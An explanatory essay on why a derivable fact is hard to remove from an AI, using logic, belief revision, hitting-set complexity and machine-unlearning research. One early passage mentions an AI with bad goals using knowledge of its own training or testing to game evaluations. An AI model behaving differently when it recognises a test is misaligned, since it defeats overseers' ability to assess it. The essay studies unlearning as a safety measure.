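# Why specific facts are hard to ban from an AI that can infer them

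## What does it mean to ban a fact from an AI?

Banning a fact from an AI system means requiring the system not to hold that fact while it continues to hold more or less everything else. For example, a model might be required not to hold that Camila Flores is the parent of Wyatt Ross. The model still holds that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, and nobody has asked for either of those facts to be removed. Anyone who holds both, and assumes that a husband's children are also his wife's, can infer the banned fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) invented this family in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* for an experiment on making language models (the text-trained programs behind chatbots) forget a fact.

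Designers want such bans for several reasons. Some knowledge is hazardous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mentions routes for synthesising chemical and biological weapon materials, and security holes in software. Other bans protect privacy. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company delete their personal data, though lawyers still dispute how far this right applies to a model trained on the data. A designer may also want an AI to lack facts about its own situation, such as how it is trained or whether it is being tested, because an AI with bad goals could use those facts to game the test. Barez and colleagues suggest removing such knowledge from trained models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead proposes a question-answering "Scientist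 AI" designed from the start to have no awareness of its situation.

### What follows from what

A proposition is the true or false claim that a declarative sentence expresses. "Camila's child is Wyatt" and "Wyatt is a child of Camila" express the same proposition, so deleting one sentence from a text doesn't necessarily delete the proposition. A premise is a proposition that an argument starts from. An inference rule is a pattern for drawing a conclusion from premises. The most familiar one, modus ponens, allows us to conclude "q" from "if p then q" and "p".

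Written out in full, the argument about Camila has three premises:

1. Camila's husband is Xavier.
2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. For any people X, Y and Z, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.

Substituting Camila, Wyatt and Xavier for X, Y and Z turns line 3 into a conditional about these three people. Lines 1 and 2 state its "if" part, so the banned fact follows by modus ponens.

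Line 3 is easy to leave off the list, but it belongs there because the conclusion depends on it as much as on the two facts. It is an assumption about families, and it can be false, since Wyatt may be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. That makes it weaker than the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* discusses that step, which never fails. Even so, many philosophers do not count it as deductively valid, because it depends on what the family words mean and not on the form of the sentences.

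A conclusion is a logical consequence of some premises when the form of the argument alone guarantees that the conclusion is true if the premises are. Logicians define this precisely in two ways. The first definition, which goes back to Alfred Tarski in the 1930s, requires the conclusion to be true under every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes the premises true. The second requires a proof of the conclusion from the premises by accepted rules. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some", the same arguments satisfy both definitions.

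Neither test checks whether the premises are true. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives a second example of a derivable fact: a model can conclude that Mount Fuji is a volcano if it holds that the mountain's summit has a crater and that volcanoes are what make craters. Meteorites make craters too, so the argument, read strictly, is a valid deduction from a false premise. A more charitable reading treats it as a good inductive argument, whose premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it.

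The deductive closure of a set of sentences K, written Cn(K), is the set of everything that follows from K. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), a survey of theories about how a reasoner should adopt and give up beliefs, sets three conditions on the operation Cn.

Inclusion: K ⊆ Cn(K). Every sentence follows from itself, so if "Camila's husband is Xavier" is in K, it is in Cn(K).

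Deductive consequence is monotonic, which means that if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Adding premises therefore never cancels a conclusion. Lines 1 to 3 yield the banned fact, and they still yield it after someone adds "Sloane Lee is a banker". They do so even after someone adds "Camila has no children", although that makes the set inconsistent. New premises can, however, cancel an inductive conclusion. From "all swans observed so far have been white" and "Smoothy is a swan", one may reasonably expect Smoothy to be white, but seeing that Smoothy is black overturns that expectation.

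Cn(K), the set of everything that follows from K, already includes conclusions drawn from other conclusions, so applying Cn again adds nothing: Cn(Cn(K)) = Cn(K). Suppose we add to lines 1 to 3 the premise that whoever has a child is a parent. Deriving "Camila is a parent" then takes two steps, the first of which derives the banned fact, but a single application of Cn already includes it.

The same survey also assumes that Cn(K) includes at least everything that ordinary propositional logic can derive from K. A set K is closed under inference when it already contains everything that follows from it, written K = Cn(K). The three numbered lines are not closed, because the banned fact follows from them but is not one of them.

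Closed sets are very large. Line 1 alone implies that Camila's husband is Xavier or Sloane Lee is a banker, and any other sentence could be attached with "or" in the same way, so no machine could store a closed set as a list. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read such a set as what a reasoner is committed to believing, which is more than she actually believes. A smaller closure is more practical for experiments. Wu and colleagues close a finite set of facts under only a fixed list of 48 rules about family relations, which keeps the result finite. Their notation places the rules outside K, whereas with Cn(K) a rule such as line 3 has to be a member of K.

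### What a ban can demand

The requirement "The model must not know that Camila is Wyatt's parent" can mean at least four things, and a system may satisfy one meaning but not another.

The designer may demand that the AI not store the fact, meaning that the AI could produce it only by working it out. This would be simple to check in a database, where a fact sits in a row that someone can delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a trained model is made up of numbers from which nobody can locate and cut out a single piece of information. Testers have to judge what a model stores from its answers or from measurements of its internal workings.

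A stricter demand is that the AI be unable to derive the fact. In the idealised version, the banned fact must lie outside Cn(K), where K is everything the AI still holds. A milder version asks only that the AI not reach the fact with the time and methods it has. The model in the opening example could satisfy the demand about storage but fail this one. Wu and colleagues call a removal "superficial" if the fact still follows from what remains, and "deep" if it does not.

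The designer may instead care only that the AI not state the fact. The designer can train the model to answer "I don't know", a technique that *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) examines, or add an output filter, a separate program that checks answers before users see them. In either case, the model may still store the fact. A filter often has to contain the banned material in some form to recognise it, so the whole system may contain a fact that the model doesn't. A model can also state a fact it hasn't stored. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model that has learned what phone numbers look like may produce a particular person's number even though its training data never included it.

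Finally, a ban can mean that the AI must not act on the fact. Suppose a school asks an AI assistant to invite the pupils' parents to a meeting, and the assistant puts Camila on the mailing list because she is Wyatt's mother. The assistant hasn't told anyone that she is his mother, but it has acted on that fact. For facts about an AI's own situation, this kind of ban most closely matches the designer's worry that the AI will behave differently when it recognises a test.

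None of the four covers what people do with the model's answers. A user can ask who Camila's husband is, ask separately who Wyatt's father is, and draw the conclusion themselves.

Researchers define "forgetting" differently, so two teams can both report that a model has forgotten something and mean different things. Barez and colleagues ask that a system neither exhibit nor retain the knowledge, which covers both its behaviour and what it stores. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) states the goal as no longer memorising the chosen information while preserving all other knowledge, and notes that definitions vary across the literature. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns what shaped the model, from suppression, which concerns its outputs.

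Bans also differ in breadth. It is clear what would break a ban on a single fact, but a ban on a subject, such as virology or the whole Ross family, covers an open-ended set of facts, and someone has to decide where it ends. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Removing only the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue takes out far more than anyone intended. Testers can check a ban on a single fact by asking about that fact in several ways. To test a ban on a subject, they use a broad sample of questions, such as WMDP, a multiple-choice set on biological, chemical and computer-security hazards.

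Knowledge of one's own situation includes both a whole subject and single facts. *Taken out of context* (2023) calls a model situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. The first condition covers a whole subject, while the second can involve a single fact, such as "I am being tested now." A model could fail the last condition despite knowing many facts about itself. If Brad Pitt woke with amnesia and read a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt, he would learn facts about Brad Pitt without learning that he is Brad Pitt. Similarly, a designer could in principle allow an AI every fact about a certain model and ban only the fact that the AI is that model.

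### How a language model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples until the network predicts its training text well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whatever the model retains about Camila and Xavier from this stage is spread across the weights.

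Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on much less material. Developers use it to adapt a model to a task, or to make it answer politely or refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights as pretraining, so it can add facts as well as change how the model behaves.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. The developer typically supplies a "forget set" of examples to lose and a "retain set" of examples to keep. The most direct method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model's weights to make the text in the forget set less probable. Many researchers measure such methods against a "gold standard", a new model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, which is usually far too expensive to build.

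Data filtering leaves the chosen material out of the training data. Developers can search documents in a way that nobody can search weights, but the collections are enormous and filters make mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses both filtering and unlearning as ways to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, and an output filter on the developer's computers doesn't protect a downloaded copy.

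A model can also get facts from its prompt, the text that a user or developer gives it at the time of use. The prompt may include a question, a long document or the results of a web search. If it mentions that Wyatt's father is Xavier, the model can use that premise in its answer without any change to its weights. A ban that applies only to the weights therefore doesn't cover premises in the prompt.

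Written-out reasoning, or chain of thought, is the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. A model asked about Wyatt's parents might write that his father is Xavier, then that Xavier is married to Camila, and then answer with her name. The model produces each new line from the text so far, including the lines it has already written, so it can use a conclusion from one step as a premise in a later one. Engineers use "inference" for any run of a trained model, whether or not the model reasons in this way. In logic, the word means drawing a conclusion from premises, so a model that merely repeats a memorised sentence performs inference only in the engineering sense.

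## Why can a derivable fact not be removed on its own?

Suppose an AI infers everything that follows from what it holds, and a designer deletes only the stored sentence "Camila's child is Wyatt". The AI still holds the two facts about Xavier and the rule about husbands' children, so it still infers the banned fact. To enforce the ban, the designer has to remove something else as well, and a short proof shows how much.

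### The proof

Let p be the banned fact and K be everything the AI holds after the removal. Suppose that K contains everything that can be inferred from it, written K = Cn(K), and that the ban has worked, so p is not in K. Let S be any support set of p, meaning a set of premises that together entail p but would not if any one were missing. The claim is that K lacks at least one member of S.

1. Suppose instead that K contains every member of S, so S ⊆ K.
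2. Deductive consequence is monotonic, so Cn(S) ⊆ Cn(K).
3. S entails p, so p is in Cn(S) and therefore in Cn(K).
4. K is closed, so Cn(K) is just K. Then p is in K, which contradicts the assumption that the ban has worked.

Nothing in the argument depends on which support set we picked, so K lacks at least one member of every support set of p.

Closure matters only in step 4. If the AI's stored beliefs are not closed, the designer can require that p not follow from them, and steps 1 to 3 then give the same result. But a reasoner that does not draw every consequence of its beliefs can hold all of S without holding p.

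Conversely, if we remove at least one member of every support set, p no longer follows. Any proof of p uses finitely many premises, and we can remove the unnecessary ones until only a support set remains. So if no support set is intact, p cannot be proved. *Local Diagnosis* credits this result to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who published it in 1994. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms from the literature on belief revision, where a support set is a "p-kernel" and an "incision function" picks at least one member of each kernel for removal. The members it picks form a hitting set.

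### One premise from each support set

It is tempting to conclude that hiding a fact means removing everything that bears on it. The proof asks for much less. Grabarnik and Kershenbaum (2009), in *Safe Reasoning over Ontologies*, give an example with three premises. (An ontology, in computing, is a structured store of facts and definitions.) They use bare letters, but we can fill them in:

- The people on project A are exactly the engineers who work in Leeds.
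- Everyone on project A has security clearance.
- The people on list E are exactly the engineers who work in Leeds and have security clearance.

Together, these premises entail that everyone on project A is on list E, but no two of them do. If that conclusion is the secret, a designer can leave any two of the premises in place.

The premise removed can also be a rule. An AI could keep both facts about Xavier and lose only the assumption that a husband's children are also his wife's, but then it could not use that assumption for any other family. Making an exception for Camila alone would avoid this loss, but the exception would point to the secret. Some rules should be removed anyway. For example, one rule on the list that Wu and colleagues use, read literally, makes a son's wife the child of his parents.

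The family example is easier to follow with fixed rules, which Wu and colleagues also use, so from here on its support sets list only facts.

### The family case with two support sets

Suppose the AI also holds that Wyatt's mother is Camila. A mother's child is her child, so this single fact entails p. The designer has already deleted the stored copy of p, which leaves two support sets:

- {husband, father}: Camila's husband is Xavier, and Wyatt's father is Xavier.
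- {mother}: Wyatt's mother is Camila.

Deleting only "mother" leaves the argument through Xavier intact, and deleting only "husband" leaves "mother" in place. The smallest hitting sets are {husband, mother} and {father, mother}. Deleting all three facts would also work, but it removes one the AI could have kept. If the designer could also delete rules, the support sets would have three and two members, giving six ways to choose one from each.

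Suppose the designer adds a seemingly redundant fact, that Xavier's wife is Camila. It entails that Camila's husband is Xavier, so it can replace "husband" and creates another support set, {wife, father}. The smallest removal is now {father, mother}. The designer could still keep "father", but only by deleting "husband", "wife" and "mother". This larger removal is also minimal, in the sense that restoring any one of the three facts brings p back.

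A careless choice can also delete a fact needlessly. Suppose the designer deletes "husband" from {husband, father}, "father" from {wife, father}, and "mother". The AI still holds "wife", so it can infer "husband" anyway, and p still doesn't follow. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) describes a repair that Hansson proposed in 1999, which restores every deleted belief that still follows from what is left. Here it restores only "husband".

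Wu and colleagues use a similar two-stage procedure on their invented data, which contain 400 family relationships among 100 people. Their program finds each combination of facts that implies the target and deletes one fact at random from any combination that is still intact. It then treats each deleted fact as a new target, because that fact might otherwise be inferred again, as "husband" can be from "wife". Finally, it restores whatever it can without making the original target inferable again. For more than half of the facts, repeated runs gave between 6 and 17 different minimal removals. Removing a single fact could require deleting more than ten. This is partly because of siblings. For example, if someone is Wyatt's sister and her mother is Camila, those two facts also imply that Camila is Wyatt's mother.

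### How the cost grows

Suppose p has n support sets with k premises each, and no premise belongs to two of them. To remove p, the designer must delete at least one premise from each set. Each set offers k choices, so there are kⁿ minimal removals. With five sets of three, the designer must delete at least five of the fifteen premises, and there are 3⁵ = 243 ways to choose one from each set. With ten sets of three, there are 59,049.

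Banning p takes fewer deletions when the arguments for it share premises. If all five arguments for p relied on the marriage between Camila and Xavier, deleting that one fact would break them all. The number of support sets is therefore a poor guide to how many deletions are needed. A better guide is how many support sets we can find, no two of which share a premise, because each of these requires its own deletion. This count is only a minimum. Any two of the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} share a premise, so the count is one, but breaking all three takes two deletions.

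Facts with many independent lines of support are therefore the hardest to ban. A designer can remove an obscure fact by deleting very little, but a famous person's parentage shows up in biographies, interviews, wills and photographs.

### Why finding the smallest removal is hard

A computer can easily try 243 choices. If the support sets overlap and involve 40 premises, there are about a trillion groups of premises to consider, and each further premise doubles the number. No known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

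We can see why by translating another problem, vertex cover, into this one. In vertex cover, we have a diagram of dots, some of them joined by lines, and the goal is to find the fewest dots such that every line has at least one chosen dot at an end. In 1972, the computer scientist Richard Karp showed that vertex cover and 20 other problems are equally hard. To translate it, we turn each dot into a premise, and for each line between dots a and b, we add the fixed rule "if a and b, then p". The support sets of p are then exactly the joined pairs, so the smallest removal that gets rid of p is the smallest choice of dots that solves vertex cover. A fast method for every case of the removal problem would therefore solve vertex cover fast as well.

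NP-hardness makes the ban with the fewest deletions hard to find in the worst case, but it doesn't make a ban impossible. One crude method is to find a support set that is still intact, delete all its members, and repeat until no intact set is left. The sets it picks don't overlap, so any successful ban must delete at least one premise from each. If no support set has more than k members, the method therefore deletes at most k times as many premises as necessary. In the family case with two support sets, it deletes three facts where two would do. Rules of thumb often do better than their guarantees. Looking back on the 1972 paper, Karp (2010) remarked in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* that such methods often come close to the best answer for NP-hard problems, and that nobody has fully explained why.

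The belief that no fast general method exists also depends on an unproved conjecture, P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he adds that even if P ≠ NP is true, practical programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

In database research, the "resilience" of a query is the smallest number of stored facts that someone must delete to make a derived answer fail. In *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility*, Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2015) worked out when this number is hard to find for queries that use each table of facts only once. The problem is NP-complete if the query contains a pattern they call a triad, and a fast method exists if it doesn't. NP-complete problems are among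 the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly. A triad is roughly three tables such that the query links any two of them without going through the third.

Family rules often use a relation twice, as in "a parent's parent is a grandparent". Freire, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2019), in *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries*, showed that some queries of this kind are NP-hard, while others reduce to the easy problem of finding how much can flow through a network of pipes. *The Complexity of Resilience for Digraph Queries* (2026) continues the classification for databases that may hold several copies of the same fact. For language models, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, treat the support for a fact as paths through a network and look for the set of links to cut that has the lowest total weight, which can also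 be found with fast methods.

All this assumes the designer has a list of the support sets. Grabarnik and Kershenbaum consider compiling a complete list impractical in general, but manageable when every rule has the form "if these facts hold, so does that one".

Removing fewer facts can also do more harm. In the 2015 paper, Freire and colleagues give an example in which deleting one stored fact removes both the unwanted conclusion and an innocent one, while deleting two other facts removes only the unwanted conclusion. A designer therefore has to decide whether to minimize lost premises or lost conclusions, and theories of belief change offer principles for choosing.

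### A cost that reaches every subject

In a closed set of beliefs, the support sets for p can include beliefs that have nothing to do with the Ross family. Let q be an unrelated belief, such as "Sloane Lee is a banker". In standard logic, "if q then p" is true whenever p is true, even if q and p are unrelated. An AI that held p and all its consequences therefore also held "If Sloane Lee is a banker, then Camila's child is Wyatt". Together with q, this implies p by modus ponens. So after the ban, for every belief q that it had, the AI must lack either q or "if q then p".

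This is true even of matters on which the AI has no opinion. Let q be "It rained in Oslo on 3 May 1950". An AI that held p also held "q or p" and "if q then p", because each follows from p. Together they imply p, since the first gives p if it didn't rain and the second gives p if it did. Removing p therefore requires removing at least one of them, and the same applies whatever sentence in the language we choose as q.

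Most of these losses are harmless. For example, the AI believed the strange conditional about Sloane Lee only because it believed p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes beliefs like this as "merely derived". In models that store only basic beliefs and derive the rest, they disappear without anyone having to delete them.

Removing a fact does real damage to other beliefs when there is independent evidence for the conditional. Suppose a genealogist tells the AI that the same careful clerk recorded Sloane's job and Wyatt's mother from the same register, so if the entry about the job is right, the entry naming Camila as Wyatt's mother is right too. Sloane's job in a bank is now a premise for a fact about Wyatt's parents. To avoid inferring that Camila is Wyatt's mother, the AI must give up its belief about the job or refuse to believe the genealogist. Because one new conditional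 can make any fact relevant, no list of relevant facts is ever final.

### Truths with no factual premises

If p is a truth of logic, such as "Either Camila is Wyatt's parent or she isn't", it can't be removed at all, because it follows without any premises. In symbols, p is in Cn(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every K, so by monotony p is in Cn(K) whatever the AI holds. The only support set of p is the empty one, which has no member to remove. Theories of belief revision make an exception for this case by requiring a removal to succeed only if the sentence isn't a logical truth.

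Mathematical truths are similar, though the reason they are hard to remove depends on where we draw the line between logic and premises. Wherever we draw it, there is no fact about the world to delete. If we count the basic laws of arithmetic as part of the logic, "83 divides 8051" follows without any premises, so no deletion can remove it. If we count those laws as premises, a designer could remove one of them, but the AI would also lose much of ordinary arithmetic.

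On this idealisation, a perfect reasoner with the usual axioms of mathematics would have believed the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 1859, when Bernhard Riemann proposed it. People had no proof until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge obtained one using Anthropic's models, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

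When a secret combines mathematics with a fact about the world, designers can still sometimes protect it by removing the fact and leaving the mathematics alone. Suppose a lock's combination is the two prime factors of its serial number, 8051. Anyone can work out that 8051 = 83 × 97, but an AI that doesn't know the serial number can't work out the combination, however good its arithmetic.

### When the evidence only makes the fact probable

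Much of what an AI infers doesn't follow deductively. The rule about husbands' children has exceptions, so the facts about Xavier only make it likely that Camila is Wyatt's parent. A designer needs a different sort of ban for this kind of evidence. An agent's credence in a claim is its degree of confidence in that claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold ban requires that the agent's credence in p, given everything else it holds, stay below some level t, say 80%.

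A weaker version of the deductive argument holds when the AI is not certain of the premises. If some premises together entail p, a coherent AI's doubt about p can't exceed the sum of its doubts about the premises. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that Camila's husband is Xavier, 99% sure that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and 85% sure of the rule about husbands' children as it applies to this family. The doubts add up to 1 + 1 + 15 = 17 percentage points, so if the AI is coherent, it must be at least 83% sure of p, which breaks the ban. If its confidence in the rule were 75%, the minimum would fall to 73%, and the ban could hold as long as nothing else supported p. The AI therefore only has to become less sure of some premises, not lose any of them completely.

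Leaving Xavier aside, suppose the AI has several weak clues that Camila is Wyatt's parent: she collects him from school, he lists her as his emergency contact, she pays for his piano lessons, and so on. Suppose it starts with a credence of 10% in p, or odds of 1 to 9, and each clue is three times as likely to turn up if Camila is his parent as if she isn't (for instance, 60% against 20%). If the clues are independent of one another in both cases, each clue triples the odds under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating credences.

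| Clues held | Odds that Camila is Wyatt's parent | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

No single clue comes close to breaking the ban, and any three together are still acceptable, but any four raise the AI's credence above the 80% limit. If the AI has ten such clues, the designer must delete seven, and there are 120 ways to choose which seven. Deleting only six achieves little, because the remaining four still give a credence of 90%.

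Real clues are rarely independent. Someone who collects a child from school is more likely than most people to be the emergency contact, whether or not they are a parent, so the second clue adds less than it does in the table. The designer therefore has to know both how strong each clue is and how the clues depend on one another.

Testing each line of evidence separately would miss the combined effect. Wang and colleagues set a confidence threshold for every path that supports the fact, and score a path by its least certain link. Four weak paths could each pass this test but together support the fact strongly enough to break the ban. The criterion also limits the model's confidence when a tester asks about the banned fact directly, but that would catch the combined effect only if the model puts the clues together when it answers.

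New information can also undo a probable conclusion, as with the black swan. If the AI learns that Camila is a paid nanny, most of the clues become weak evidence that she is Wyatt's parent. A designer could therefore satisfy a threshold ban by adding a fact and deleting nothing, although this would mean telling the AI something false if Camila isn't a nanny. If she is a nanny, a privacy filter that deletes her job would backfire by raising the AI's credence that she is Wyatt's parent.

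A confidence threshold also permits good guesses. An AI might assign a 70% probability to Camila and 7.5% to each of four other women. It would comply with a ban set at 80% confidence, but anyone who asked for its best guess would still get her name.

### Could the designer ban only the combination?

A designer may object that neither fact about Xavier is a secret, and propose permitting "husband" and "father" separately while forbidding only holding both. At any one moment, this ban works. It meets the proof's condition, since a K that contains only one of the two facts contains no complete support set. Grabarnik and Kershenbaum's three premises can be handled the same way, by permitting any two and forbidding all three together.

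A ban on a combination of facts causes trouble when the AI learns new ones. Suppose that on Monday it reads about Camila's wedding and learns "husband". On Tuesday it finds a birth notice that names Xavier as Wyatt's father. It must ignore the notice, forget the wedding, or give up the rule that connects them. If it keeps the wedding and the rule, "father" is no longer permitted. The ban on the combination has become a ban on a single fact, determined by the order in which the AI read the two documents.

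That new ban has the same problem, because "Wyatt's father is Xavier" is also derivable, for instance from the facts that Wyatt has a sister and that her father is Xavier. Refusing to read the birth notice is therefore not enough to keep "father" out. The AI must also lack at least one premise from every support set for "father", and each of those premises may itself be derivable.

Another copy of the AI, under the same ban, might read the birth notice first and so have to stay ignorant of the wedding. Both copies comply with the ban, but if they exchange notes, each will have both facts and can derive p.

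Something also has to check each new fact before the AI accepts it. With simple rules, this is much easier than finding the smallest removal, because a program only has to work out what follows from the old facts and the new one together. But the checks must continue as the AI reads more documents. In the example with five separate support sets of three, an AI that eventually comes across all fifteen premises must refuse or forget at least five of them, and do so again whenever they reappear. Once it accepts a complete support set, monotony means that p will follow whatever else it learns, unless it gives up one of those premises.

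## Which beliefs should go, and can the banned one come back?

To ban a derivable fact, a designer has to remove a hitting set, and there are usually several. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational agent should choose which beliefs to give up. Known as AGM after their initials, it still dominates the study of belief change. Alchourrón and Makinson came to it from work on legal codes, where a similar problem arises if lawmakers repeal a provision that the remaining ones still imply.

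AGM describes three ways of changing a closed set of beliefs K. Expansion, written K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing. Revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing. A ban calls for contraction. Afterwards the AI should have no opinion on whether Camila is Wyatt's parent, rather than believe she isn't.

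### Keeping as much as possible

AGM assumes that information is valuable, so an agent that must give something up should give up as little as it can. Take three beliefs about the Ross family, where p is again the banned fact that Camila's child is Wyatt:

- a: Camila's husband is Xavier.
- b: Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- The rule: if a and b, then p.

A remainder is a set of the AI's beliefs that doesn't entail p but would if any of the AI's other beliefs were added back. The three remainders here are {a, b}, {a, rule} and {b, rule}.

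A selection function picks the remainders most worth keeping, and the AI keeps only the beliefs that appear in all of them. This procedure is called partial meet contraction. "Meet" is a mathematical term for what several sets have in common.

| Remainders selected | What the AI keeps |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a and b |
| {a, b} and {a, rule} | a |
| All three | None of the three |

The middle row suits a designer who wants to keep a but has no reason to prefer b to the rule. The AI gives up both b and the rule instead of choosing between them arbitrarily.

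AGM applies the same procedure to a closed set K, whose remainders are infinitely large. The result always meets six conditions, or postulates:

- Closure: what is left still contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: p no longer follows, unless p is a truth of logic.
- Inclusion: the AI gains no new beliefs.
- Vacuity: if the AI didn't believe p, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: removing a logically equivalent sentence has the same result, so the wording of p doesn't matter.
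- Recovery: adding p back restores everything the AI lost with it. In symbols, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

Conversely, any operation on a closed set that meets all six postulates is a partial meet contraction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Anyone who dislikes what partial meet contraction does must therefore reject at least one of the postulates. Some critics reject Inclusion, because people usually give up a belief after learning something new, and the new information should then be among their beliefs. This objection matters less for a ban, where the designer wants p gone even though the AI has learned nothing that casts doubt on it.

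### Ranking beliefs by their value

The postulates don't determine whether the AI should give up its belief about the marriage or its belief about Wyatt's father. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how useful they are for inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the lowest-ranked ones. A law of nature, for example, would usually rank above a single observation because it explains more.

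The ranking has to be logically consistent. If one belief entails another, the entailed belief must rank at least as high, because the AI can't give it up and keep the belief that entails it. The conjunction "a and b" ranks the same as the lower-ranked of a and b, because giving up either one means giving up the conjunction.

Suppose the AI ranks the rule highest, then the marriage, then the fact about Wyatt's father. Together these three beliefs entail p, so p must rank at least as high as the lowest of them. If p ranks the same as "Wyatt's father is Xavier", contraction removes that belief and keeps the other two.

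Formally, a belief q survives the removal of p if "p or q" ranks above p. Gärdenfors admits in *Belief Revision*, an introduction to the theory, that this comparison is somewhat counterintuitive. Its advantage is that the ranking determines the result, which satisfies all six postulates.

The entrenchment ranking measures how much the AI would lose by giving up a belief, but a lasting ban also depends on how likely the AI is to encounter that belief again. A fact that appears in one old birth register may be safer to remove than an equally useful rule that the AI would relearn from any family's records.

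### Why a small removal leaves a way back

Recovery implies that whenever the AI loses another belief y along with p, it keeps the conditional "if p then y". This is because Recovery requires y to return if p does, so the remaining beliefs together with p must entail y. The remaining beliefs must therefore already contain the conditional.

We can also picture a set of beliefs as the list of possible worlds that the AI hasn't ruled out. While the AI believes p, p is true in every world on the list. To stop believing p, it has to add some worlds where p is false, and an AGM contraction adds only worlds of that kind. If the AI later relearns p, it crosses off exactly the worlds it added, so it gets back the original list and all its original beliefs.

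These conditionals lead from p to the other lost beliefs. A designer should worry more about conditionals that lead back to p, and their number depends on how many remainders the AI selects. If the AI selects only one, it loses as little as possible. But a remainder is so large that restoring any lost belief y brings back p, so the remainder must contain "if y then p". Because the AI then has conditionals in both directions, relearning any one lost belief lets it infer p, and from p all the rest.

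Even unrelated facts can bring p back. Suppose the AI has no opinion on whether it rained in Oslo on 3 May 1950. A remainder always contains exactly one of "it rained or p" and "it didn't rain or p". It can't contain both, because together they entail p. If it contains "it didn't rain or p", the AI can infer p on learning that it rained. If it contains "it rained or p", the AI can infer p on learning that it didn't. In the same way, for every yes-or-no question on which the AI has no opinion, one of the two answers restores the banned fact.

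Selecting every remainder almost closes off these routes, but the AI loses Sloane Lee's job and everything else it knew about the world. It keeps only what would follow from p's being false, including useless conditionals such as "if Camila's child is Wyatt, then Sloane Lee is a banker". A new belief then brings p back only if it entails p on its own. Partial meet contraction lets the designer choose something in between, balancing how much knowledge the AI loses against how many ways p can return.

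### The shoplifter who becomes a mass murderer

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the trouble with Recovery using a man called George, an example we can adapt to a privacy ban. An AI believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore that he is a criminal. The designer bans the belief that he is a criminal. Since mass murderers are criminals, the AI has to give up both beliefs, but Recovery requires it to keep the conditional "if George is a criminal, then he is a mass murderer".

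The AI then reads that George is a shoplifter. It infers that he is a criminal and, from the conditional, that he is a mass murderer. After reading a report of petty theft, the AI has returned to a far more serious accusation, for which it has no new evidence.

The belief that George is a criminal returned because shoplifting entails it, which would happen under any theory of contraction unless the AI refused to believe the report. The belief that he is a mass murderer returned because of Recovery. A narrower ban could have prevented the second return. If the designer had banned only "George is a mass murderer" and let the AI keep "George is a criminal", the AI would have had to give up the conditional, which together with "George is a criminal" entails the banned belief. The report about shoplifting would then not have brought the banned belief back.

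In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either is the novel.

Recovery has some intuitive appeal. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up where she started. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) traces the principle to a 1982 paper by Gärdenfors, who thought it reasonable that removing a belief and adding it back should restore all the old beliefs. In his later introduction, Gärdenfors says Recovery lets an agent undo a contraction, and calls it the most controversial of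 the AGM postulates for contraction. The ability to undo a contraction is useful to someone who removed a belief by mistake, but much less welcome to a designer who wants the belief to stay away.

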